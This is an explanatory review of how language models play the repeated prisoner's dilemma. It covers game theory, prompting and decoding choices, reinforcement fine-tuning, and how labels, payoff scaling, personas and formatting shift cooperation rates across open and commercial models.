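# Language model agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: the effects of prompts and training rewards

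## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a language model plays it

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any one round, but two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect. Economists, biologists and philosophers have long used the game to study when self-interested players can sustain cooperation. Researchers now also have large language models play it, treating their text output as moves, and some train the models on the game. They study how a model's play changes with the prompt or the training reward. A change might come from the payoffs, the wording or the training, and the experiments differ mainly in which of these they hold fixed.

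### A single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners leniency for confessing against the other. Experiments with language models replace the prison terms with points. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trains agents on the payoffs below, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses the same payoffs. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first, then the opponent's.

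| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the opponent cooperates, the agent gets 3 points for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the opponent defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns one more point either way, so game theorists call it the dominant move. The same reasoning holds for the opponent, and two players who follow it end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

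A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the opponent's strategy. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

### Why repetition matters

Repeating the game lets each player reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Much of the research relies on three fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

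If a game continues with probability p after each round, an agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). An agent that always defects earns 4 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, because tit-for-tat answers each defection with another. Its expected total is 4 + p/(1 − p), which is less than the cooperator's when p exceeds one third. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 4 and 0 points in turn, and it also does worse than the cooperator when p exceeds one third. Above that threshold, steady cooperation is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat. At a continuation probability of 0.95, the expected totals are 60 points for always cooperating and 23 for always defecting.

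The threshold depends on the payoff matrix. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) awarded 5 points for one-sided defection, which raises the threshold to two thirds. They also applied a discount factor of 0.9 to each later round. Mathematically, a discount factor works much like a continuation probability, and at 0.9 cooperation still earns much more than defection.

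Two tit-for-tat players therefore form a Nash equilibrium in a long game. So do two players who always defect, since neither can gain by cooperating alone. By the folk theorem, a long enough game has equilibria with any frequency of mutual cooperation, from none to all, so self-interest alone does not determine how an agent will play. Defecting against tit-for-tat is not a Nash equilibrium in a long game, because the defector earns 1 point a round when it could earn 3, although Tennant and colleagues describe it as a classic one. Defection is the best choice for an agent that counts only the current round.

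If both players know which round is last, theory predicts that they defect in every round. Nobody can punish a last-round defection, so both players defect in that round. Both can foresee this, so their play in the second-to-last round can't influence the last, and they defect in that round too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. It requires the players to be certain of each other's rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat mechanically, knowing which round is last makes little difference. Over ten rounds, an agent's best play is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 31 points instead of the 30 for cooperating throughout.

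Experimenters handle the end of the game in different ways. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, ran thirty-round games but told the model only that another round was likely. The tournament in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) had one version with exactly 50 rounds and another in which each turn had a 5 per cent chance of ending the game. Piche and colleagues trained on ten-round games and found no difference in practice between fixed and random lengths.

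### Strategies as four probabilities

Many strategies look back only one round. Four things can have happened in that round, so four probabilities of cooperating describe the strategy completely, apart from its opening move. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, write the standard strategies in this form:

| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the agent cooperated | After only the agent defected | After both defected |
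|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 4 and switches after 0 or 1. A strategy's probabilities of cooperating can also lie between 0 and 1. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, forgives some defections. The version among the fixed opponents in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) forgives 10 per cent of them, so its four probabilities are 1, 0.1, 1 and 0.1.

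We can use the table to work out how a game unfolds. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the table entry for the offender is 1, so it cooperates, while the entry for the victim is 0, so it defects. The two then keep taking turns defecting, for an average of 2 points each. Two win-stay-lose-shift players recover quickly. After a one-sided defection, both have a 0, so both defect once. Both then have a 1 and resume cooperating. Language models often make such accidental defections if their moves are sampled at random, which is common.

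We can fill in the same four columns for a language model by measuring how often it cooperates after each outcome. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a strategic fingerprint. One model in its three-way contest cooperated 47.3 per cent of the time after rounds in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, whereas tit-for-tat never cooperates after such a round.

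William Press and Freeman Dyson proved a result that *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) relies on: in an infinite game, a player that remembers only one round earns the same against any opponent as it would against some opponent that also remembers only one round. A longer memory therefore gives an opponent no extra control over that player's earnings. But a short record does make opponents hard to tell apart. After a round of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and always defect look identical, although the best response to tit-for-tat is to restore cooperation and the best response to always defect is to keep defecting. Das and Dube showed their model the last ten rounds, but it still increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always defect as mutual defections accumulated in the record.

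Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. All 63 entrants in the second knew the results of the first. Tennant and colleagues chose it as a training opponent because it is forgiving, hard to exploit and easy to interpret. But it came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's set-up. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) analysed 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found no single one that did well across diverse conditions. An agent that learns to play tit-for-tat has therefore learned a sensible strategy, but not one that does well under all conditions.

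### From prompt to move

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To use the model as a player, an experimenter writes a prompt with the rules and the state (what happened earlier) and gives each move an action label. The experimenter treats the model's continuation of the prompt as its move.

The prompt that Tennant and colleagues used for training begins with a line about a game against another agent, followed by a small table of points, both players' last moves and the points these earned. It ends with a question about which action would achieve the highest possible score and an instruction to answer with only a label. The labels are action1 for cooperating and action2 for defecting. Tennant and colleagues left out the words "prisoner's dilemma", "cooperation" and "defection" because they wanted the model to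 respond to the game in the prompt rather than retrieve a memorised answer. They kept the request for the highest score under every training reward, including rewards that had nothing to do with the agent's own score.

Other studies disguised the game in similar ways. Piche and colleagues labelled the moves A and B. Gao and Raffo presented them as the colours blue and yellow and asked for a single letter. The studies differ more in how many past rounds the prompt includes. Tennant and colleagues include one, Das and Dube include ten, and Gao and Raffo include the full history in games between fixed partners. An agent can only respond to what its prompt contains, so these choices limit which strategies it can play.

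The model gives each possible next token a score, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. An experimenter with access to the scores can calculate how likely the model is to choose each action. Das and Dube did this by asking a multiple-choice question and converting only the scores of the permitted letters. Most experimenters instead let the model answer and record the result. If a label consists of two tokens, as action1 and action2 do in the model that Tennant and colleagues trained, its probability is the probability of the first token multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

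The two common ways to choose a token from the probabilities are sampling, which draws one at random according to those probabilities, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, because the software divides every score by it before applying the softmax. Suppose the label for cooperating has a score one unit higher than the label for defecting, and no other token can be chosen. The model then cooperates 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the cooperation rate approaches 100 per cent, which is the result of greedy decoding.

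Greedy decoding limits what an experiment can show, because it turns each of the four probabilities into 0 or 1. A model that favours cooperation by 51 to 49 then looks the same as one that favours it by 99 to 1, and a small change of wording can flip the recorded move while barely changing the underlying probabilities. Sampling avoids this, but the experimenter needs many repetitions to estimate each probability, and whether models randomise sensibly is a separate question.

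Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. By the time such a model reaches the label, the preceding text has often almost determined the choice, and the randomness comes from which text the model happened to write. Das and Dube probed one such model after each sentence of its reasoning and found that the probability of defecting usually reached its final value only about 98 per cent of the way through.

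### Answers that are not moves

A legal answer is exactly one of the permitted labels, but a model can also ask for more information or put the label in a sentence. Gao and Raffo discarded illegal answers and repeated the prompt until the model answered B or Y. Constrained generation prevents illegal answers by suppressing every token except the labels. Tennant and colleagues decided against it for training, partly because they worried that restricting the output could hide undesirable behaviour. They instead gave each illegal answer a reward of −6, lower than any legal move could earn, and did not pass the answer on to the opponent as a move. The model still never produced a legal label in about one in six of their early runs, and they excluded those runs from the analysis.

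How researchers handle illegal answers affects the cooperation rate they report. Suppose a model gives the cooperative label 45 per cent of the time, the other label 15 per cent, and something else 40 per cent. Asking again until it gives a legal answer produces a cooperation rate of 75 per cent, while counting illegal answers as a separate category produces 45 per cent. If a new prompt makes a model follow the required format less often, its cooperation can therefore seem to rise or fall without any change in how it chooses between the two moves.

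### Training a model on the game

Fine-tuning adjusts the numerical weights of a model that has already had its general training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of prompts and desired answers, and each step makes the desired answer more probable. The model learns to imitate these answers, so someone has to decide beforehand what good play is.

In reinforcement learning, the agent plays, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that did better than expected. This requires no example answers. The reward can be the agent's own payoff, the combined payoff of both players, or a penalty for breaking a rule. Because the agent learns from the moves it has made, one that almost never cooperates learns almost nothing about the rewards of cooperating.

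Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually trains a second model to predict the reward the agent can expect from its current position. It also limits how far a single update can change the probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a second model for this. It samples several attempts at the same task and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, so the agent learns nothing when all the attempts earn the same. If four attempts earn 30, 20, 20 and 10 points, the first is 10 above average and the last is 10 below, so training makes the first attempt's moves more probable and the last attempt's moves less probable.

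Training on a narrow reward can damage a model's other abilities, such as writing coherent text. Researchers usually counter this with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. Tennant and colleagues used this penalty with PPO. Piche and colleagues used a GRPO-style method and set the penalty to zero for the prisoner's dilemma, but not for their two more complicated games.

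Both groups also saved computing power with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns has 4 million entries. LoRA represents the change to it as the product of two thin matrices, which have 256,000 entries in total if their width, called the rank, is 64. Tennant and colleagues used that rank and trained about 5 per cent as many parameters as the original model has. The added weights also take up little storage, so Piche and colleagues could keep many earlier versions of an agent and use them as opponents.

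The studies that economize in these ways also use small models. Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a 2024 Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor because they wanted their findings to apply to agents small enough to run on personal devices. Piche and colleagues trained models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. All of these models are far smaller and less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, and a large model might well respond differently to the same reward.

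## How rewording the game changes the play of models not trained on it

An experimenter can rename the moves of a game, multiply its payoffs or translate its rules without changing which strategies score best. Language models often play differently after such a change, even when nobody has trained them on the game. We need to know how large these effects are before judging how training changed an agent. When a new prompt shifts a trained agent's cooperation rate by 30 percentage points, the training is a likely cause only if the same prompt shifts the original model's rate by much less.

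### Five versions of one game

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changed a prompt step by step and recorded how four open models played each version. The models were Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B from Meta and Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba, where the last number is the parameter count in billions. All four date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models. Each played 50 rounds against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points each, mutual defection 1 each, and one-sided defection 5 to the defector and 0 to the other player. The prompt asked the model to maximise its own total payoff, listed the payoffs and all earlier moves, and requested a one-word answer. There were five versions:

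1. **Named:** the prompt contained the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" and a hint that both players defect at the Nash equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is better for both.
2. **No hint:** the name stayed and the hint went.
3. **Unnamed:** the title became "Two-Player Decision Task".
4. **Rescaled:** every payoff was doubled and increased by 1, so that 3, 0, 5 and 1 became 7, 1, 11 and 3.
5. **Disguised:** Circle and Square replaced the labels Cooperate and Defect.

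The table gives the first player's average cooperation rate in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs where it is above zero.

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No hint | 3 ± 1 | 100 | 100 | 91 ± 13 |
| Unnamed | 51 ± 39 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 ± 16 |
| Disguised | 72 ± 32 | 52 ± 13 | 36 ± 29 | 47 ± 21 |

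The three larger models cooperated in at least 89 per cent of rounds when the actions were labelled Cooperate and Defect, but in about half or fewer when they were labelled Circle and Square. Their steady cooperation under the original labels therefore can't have come from working out that cooperation is worthwhile in a long game, because changing the labels doesn't change that calculation.

The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, behaved differently. It almost always defected when the prompt named the game, but cooperated 51 per cent of the time without the name. The large standard deviation means that some of those runs were mostly cooperative and others mostly not. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the model defected because it recognised the game, not because it had compared the payoffs. Its cooperation rose to 100 per cent after the rescaling. This looks like an effect of larger numbers,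 but each reworded version had only three to five sampled runs, too few to separate a real effect from chance when runs differ this much. The same caution applies to Qwen2.5-72B, whose cooperation fell from 100 to 91 per cent without the hint. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say the hint had no effect, which is a little stronger than the data allow.

Greedy decoding would have given misleading cooperation rates in the disguised game. With it, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round and Qwen2.5-32B in 8 per cent of rounds, compared with 47 and 36 per cent when the experimenters sampled the moves.

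Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 random two-player games with the labels Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas, with the same conflict of incentives as the prisoner's dilemma. In these six, Llama-3-70B cooperated in 7 to 39 per cent of rounds, Qwen2.5-32B in 4 to 11 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B in at most 1 per cent. Part of this drop may come from the payoffs, which differed between the two players, and mutual cooperation sometimes gained each player only one point.

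Models that cooperated little in the dilemmas could still be poor at finding equilibria. Qwen2.5-72B's play came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of all 48 games, Qwen2.5-32B's in 17 per cent, Llama-3-8B's in 8 per cent and Llama-3-70B's in none.

### What the internal readouts add

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal vector, and converts the last layer's vector into scores for possible next tokens. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used this technique to compare the probabilities of Cooperate and Defect on 50 prompts with invented histories in which both players had always defected.

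In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, Defect was the more probable answer through the first 24. The probability of Cooperate then rose steeply to 95 per cent near the end, but fell to 39 per cent at the last layer. In Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, it rose similarly late, to 97 per cent in both, but then fell less, to 82 and 59 per cent respectively.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mistakenly argue that the size of the final drop matches how often each model cooperates when it reasons step by step. They measure play by its distance from equilibrium, so a distance of zero means constant defection. Llama-3-70B had a distance of zero when it reasoned, but their comparison counts this as full cooperation. It had the most cooperative readout, yet it defected most consistently. The readouts agree better with the one-word answers, where Llama-3-8B defected and the other two models cooperated, but three models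 provide little evidence.

The evidence about labels is stronger. Llama-3-8B showed the late surge in all four versions with the labels Cooperate and Defect, but not in the disguised version. Six of the random games produced no surge either. With neutral labels, the final readout gave a probability of 85 to 93 per cent to whichever move the history repeated.

But the surge can't fully explain the model's behaviour. Across the four versions with the original labels, the final probability of cooperating stayed between 36 and 39 per cent, while actual cooperation ranged from 2 to 100 per cent. One reason may be that the prompts for the internal measurements, unlike those in the ladder, asked for step-by-step reasoning and lacked chat formatting.

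At least one internal feature of Llama-3-8B affects whether it cooperates. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos contrasted prompts to extract a direction in the model's internal vectors, then fixed the vectors' component along that direction at a single layer. Moving this component from its lowest to its highest setting raised the probability of cooperating from 0 to 92.5 per cent, and the model still wrote fluent text. But the extraction method is unreliable. When they repeated it on fresh prompts, they got a nearly perpendicular direction that gave very little control. Nobody has tried the intervention on the larger models.

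They also compared Llama-3-8B with its base model, the version before Meta trained it to follow instructions. The base model had an even stronger surge, to about 99 per cent, and no final drop. This suggests that the tendency to complete such prompts with Cooperate comes from the original training on large amounts of text, and that instruction training weakened it. The comparison covers only one pair of models and used an earlier procedure that the experimenters replaced for their main results.

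### Reasoning before the move

Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the larger models' play as much as the labels did. All three had cooperated in every round of the named game, but with this request Llama-3-70B defected in almost every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report distances from equilibrium, which are twice the cooperation rate if both players cooperate equally often. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-32B cooperated about 22 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-72B about 15 per cent, with large differences between runs. Llama-3-8B stayed at about 2 per cent.

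A different instruction, which allowed reasoning that the opponent would not see, had a weaker and less consistent effect. Under this instruction, the larger models cooperated roughly 40 to 70 per cent of the time.

Reasoning brought the models closer to the single-round equilibrium but lowered their earnings. Llama-3-70B's fell from 3 points a round to about 1. The prompt still contained the hint that both players defect at the Nash equilibrium. The experimenters tried removing this hint only with one-word answers, so we don't know whether the models reasoned from the payoffs or from the hint. We also can't tell from this experiment whether released reasoning models show the same pattern.

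### Colour labels and human players

Some models cooperate in most rounds even when the moves have neutral labels. Gao and Raffo called the moves blue and yellow, and compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds of the same game in a 2022 experiment. The people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 7B chose blue, the cooperative move, in every round of both conditions. Google's Gemma 7B cooperated 93 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 88 per cent with changing partners, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87 per cent in both conditions.

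The human players cooperated less when their partners changed each round, but Microsoft's Phi Mini MoE cooperated more, 50 per cent of the time compared with 28 per cent with a fixed partner. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also cooperated more with changing partners. Players have less reason to cooperate with a changing partner, who cannot reciprocate in the next round, yet only Gemma cooperated noticeably less, by 5 percentage points.

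Gao and Raffo ran no version with the labels Cooperate and Defect, so the effect of the colour labels can't be isolated. Their prompt always listed blue, the cooperative choice, first, so a model that prefers the first option would appear highly cooperative. The prompt also instructed the model to act as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. In the changing-partner condition, the opponent had no memory of earlier rounds, unlike opponents in the human experiment. Gao and Raffo leave repeated independent runs to future work.

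### Multiplying the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves every best response and every equilibrium unchanged, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play as before. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this on five commercial models with ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Each model played copies of itself, and the 10,000 ten-round games were divided evenly among the models, the multipliers and five languages.

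The prompts described a criminal interrogation and gave the outcomes as penalties for the model to minimise. Option A meant defecting and Option B meant cooperating. At a multiplier of 1, the players got a penalty of 2 each if both cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got 10. Each prompt also included a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

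The first two columns of numbers in the table show each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rates across the ten multipliers. The last two show how many percentage points more often the model cooperated under the cooperative persona than under the selfish one. A negative number means the model cooperated more under the selfish persona.

| Model | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Persona effect, multiplier 0.1 or less | Persona effect, multiplier 0.25 or more |
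|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 | 49.4 | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

All five models responded to the multiplier by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary in size. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the penalties grew, while Qwen3 became slightly less so. Averaging the five models hides much of this variation, since the average moves by only 15.4 points over the whole range, compared with 63.6 for Grok. Most of the large changes happened at or below a multiplier of 1.

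In some theories of imperfect players, the size of the stakes can affect play. In the simulated populations that Han and colleagues used for comparison, players tend to imitate others who earn more, and larger payoffs make this imitation more reliable. But the strategy of always defecting became more common at high stakes under all 80 combinations of parameters, the opposite of what Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano did. People respond to stakes too, though usually modestly and mostly when the stakes are large relative to their income.

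All five models cooperated more when the prompt gave them a selfish persona, as long as no penalty in the prompt was above 1. Qwen3 and Grok did this at every multiplier. Han and colleagues list several possible causes, including the rarity of such small numbers in training text and differences in how companies train their models, but their experiment can't show which are responsible.

The same pattern would appear if a model misread the penalties as points to be won. The numbers would still form a prisoner's dilemma, but with the moves reversed. Two players who choose Option A would get 6 each, two who choose Option B would get 2 each, and a player who chooses B against A would get 10. Option B would then be the selfish move, so a model correctly following a selfish persona would choose it, and the researchers would record this as cooperation. Han and colleagues checked that they had scored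 the moves correctly, but these checks do not show that the models understood the task.

The mistake is easy to make. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, used the same matrix with older models and three multipliers. It ranked 10 as the best payoff but still counted Option B as cooperation.

The prompt's language also affected how often the models cooperated and how strongly they responded to the multiplier. Within each model, the gap between the lowest and highest cooperation rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others. English produced the largest gap in four of the five models, but no language produced the most cooperation in all five.

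We can't attribute these differences to language alone. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties and then asked the model to maximise its reward, so their instructions were contradictory. Comparisons between multipliers within one language avoid this problem, because the contradiction stays the same.

### The format of personas and histories

The layout of a persona can also change how a model plays. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote one persona as a short paragraph, a bullet list and a table. The persona was a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns and stays competitive. The game lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the researchers ran each condition 30 times.

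When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the paragraph, 23 per cent with the bullet list and about 97 per cent with the table. The three texts were close in meaning but differed in emphasis. For example, the paragraph mentioned staying competitive at the end of a longer sentence, while the list made it a separate instruction. Some of the difference in cooperation may therefore come from emphasis as well as layout.

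Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed strategies: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and random play. This let them test whether a format has a larger effect when two models respond to each other. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when they replaced the paragraph with another format. For fixed opponents, each figure is the average size of the four changes, regardless of direction. Against a copy, cooperation always fell.

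| Model | Bullet list, fixed opponents | Bullet list, copy of itself | Table, fixed opponents | Table, copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

The effect of the bullet list grew in three models and shrank in DeepSeek. The effect of the table grew in Gemini and shrank in GPT-5.2 and Claude. Retaliation could explain the increases, because a format that makes one early defection more likely can then lead to a series of them. The fixed strategies other than tit-for-tat never retaliate. The larger models in the five-version experiment did retaliate. They cooperated with each other in every round, but when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired them with Llama-3-8B, both players soon defected almost all the time.

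The shrinking effect in GPT-5.2 is harder to explain. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier position paper on the same experiments, reports that against an opponent that always cooperates, the model earned 2 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph. That is the largest possible difference, since cooperating against this opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. With the table, GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected from the first round, before seeing any of the opponent's moves. Yet it cooperated in almost every round against a copy of itself. The opponent's behaviour can't explain different first moves, so the prompts for the two set-ups probably differed in some other way too.

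Ye and colleagues then kept the paragraph persona and changed the description of the game. One version replaced cooperating and defecting with treating the other person fairly and exploiting them. This raised cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 19.3 percentage points and between copies of DeepSeek by 2.2, and had no statistically significant effect on Claude or Gemini. GPT-5.2 had already reached 98.2 per cent cooperation with the same persona in the test of formats, so it must have started much lower in this test to rise by 19.3 points. The reason is not clear from the published description.

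Another version described cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier. With this wording, Claude cooperated 3.3 percentage points more often and DeepSeek 6.7 percentage points less often. But the description is wrong for a single round, where a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing. A model may therefore believe it has been given false information about the game.

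The format of the history mattered least. The researchers presented earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. Only GPT-5.2 showed statistically significant changes, the largest of which was 6.2 points. Gemini's cooperation differed by up to 13.8 points, but its runs varied too much to rule out chance.

### Business partners and friends

The most striking framing result comes from single decisions rather than repeated games. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma inside five different stories, including a meeting between two chief executives and a chat between two friends. They collected 300 separate decisions for each combination of model, game and story. The prompts contained no earlier rounds, and GPT-4 called the meeting a one-time event when they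 asked it to explain a choice.

In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) later turned the business and friendship stories into a benchmark. They ran no models, but read the cooperation rates off the original charts and converted them into approximate counts. By their estimates, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business story and cooperated 98.7 per cent of the time in the friendship story. From the business story to the friendship story, the cooperation rate rose from 3.3 to 91.3 per cent for LLaMa-2 and from 8.7 to 32.3 per cent for GPT-3.5.

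The benchmark's main figure is a 30.7-point rise in cooperation, averaged over the three models and four games. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reduced all the effects by 30 per cent to see whether their conclusion would survive, so the figure should not be taken as a measurement. Their work adds a useful definition but no independent evidence that the effect exists.

Lorè and Heydari also changed the payoffs while keeping the stories fixed, which tests whether a model responds to incentives. In one of their games, cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does. GPT-4 always cooperated in this game, but GPT-3.5 still mostly defected. GPT-3.5 was also the most stable of the three models across stories, so a model can give stable answers because it ignores the payoffs.

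### Which rewordings should matter

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues call two descriptions of a game payoff-equivalent if each move in one corresponds to a move in the other, and corresponding pairs of moves give both players the same payoffs. Descriptions remain payoff-equivalent when the moves are relabeled, the options are reordered, the text is accurately translated or the history is laid out differently. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them changes the numbers but not the incentives. For example, the rescaled payoffs of 7, 1, 11 and 3 give the same two-thirds threshold for cooperating with tit-for-tat as the original 3, 0, 5 and 1.

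Even with equal incentives, a long game has several equilibria, so a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A label such as Cooperate might reasonably lead two players to expect cooperation from each other, just as the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" might lead them to expect defection. These expectations could justify some of the differences between copies of the same model, but not when the prompt reveals that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, because the best response is then the same under any labels.

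Other rewordings change the problem itself, and an agent would play badly if it ignored them. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 why it had cooperated with a friend, it answered that the goal was to benefit the friendship. If the friendship has value, the points are no longer the whole payoff, and cooperating can be the better choice even in a single round. People also cooperate more when an experimenter presents the game as a community matter than when it is set on Wall Street. Giving the agent a selfish or kind persona also changes its goal, and changing its partner after every round removes much of the reason to reciprocate.

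Leaving out the payoffs belongs to neither group. The prompt could then describe more than one game, and the model has to infer the incentives from the remaining words.

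## How cooperation differs between released models and between reasoning and non-reasoning models

Given the same prompt, some released models cooperate far more than others. Comparing them does not show why, because companies train models of different sizes, on different data and with different methods. Even successive models from one company usually differ in several of these ways.

### Providers and generations

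The broadest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, for which Felipe Affonso had 25 models from seven companies play 38 games. Sixteen models, most of them cheap to run, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing. Nine more capable models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. In the prisoner's dilemma, there were 13 fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, always defect and random play. The prompt included the full history and the total number of rounds, usually ten. Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F, and randomised both the letters and their order.

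Affonso describes the models as converging on competitive rationality, meaning that they scored similarly in games of coordination, bidding and strategic reasoning. Their coordination rates, for example, all lay between 0.62 and 0.85. Cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but the ratio is so large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero.

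The table shows seven of the models. All figures are percentages of rounds in which the model cooperated.

| Model | All rounds | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
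| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

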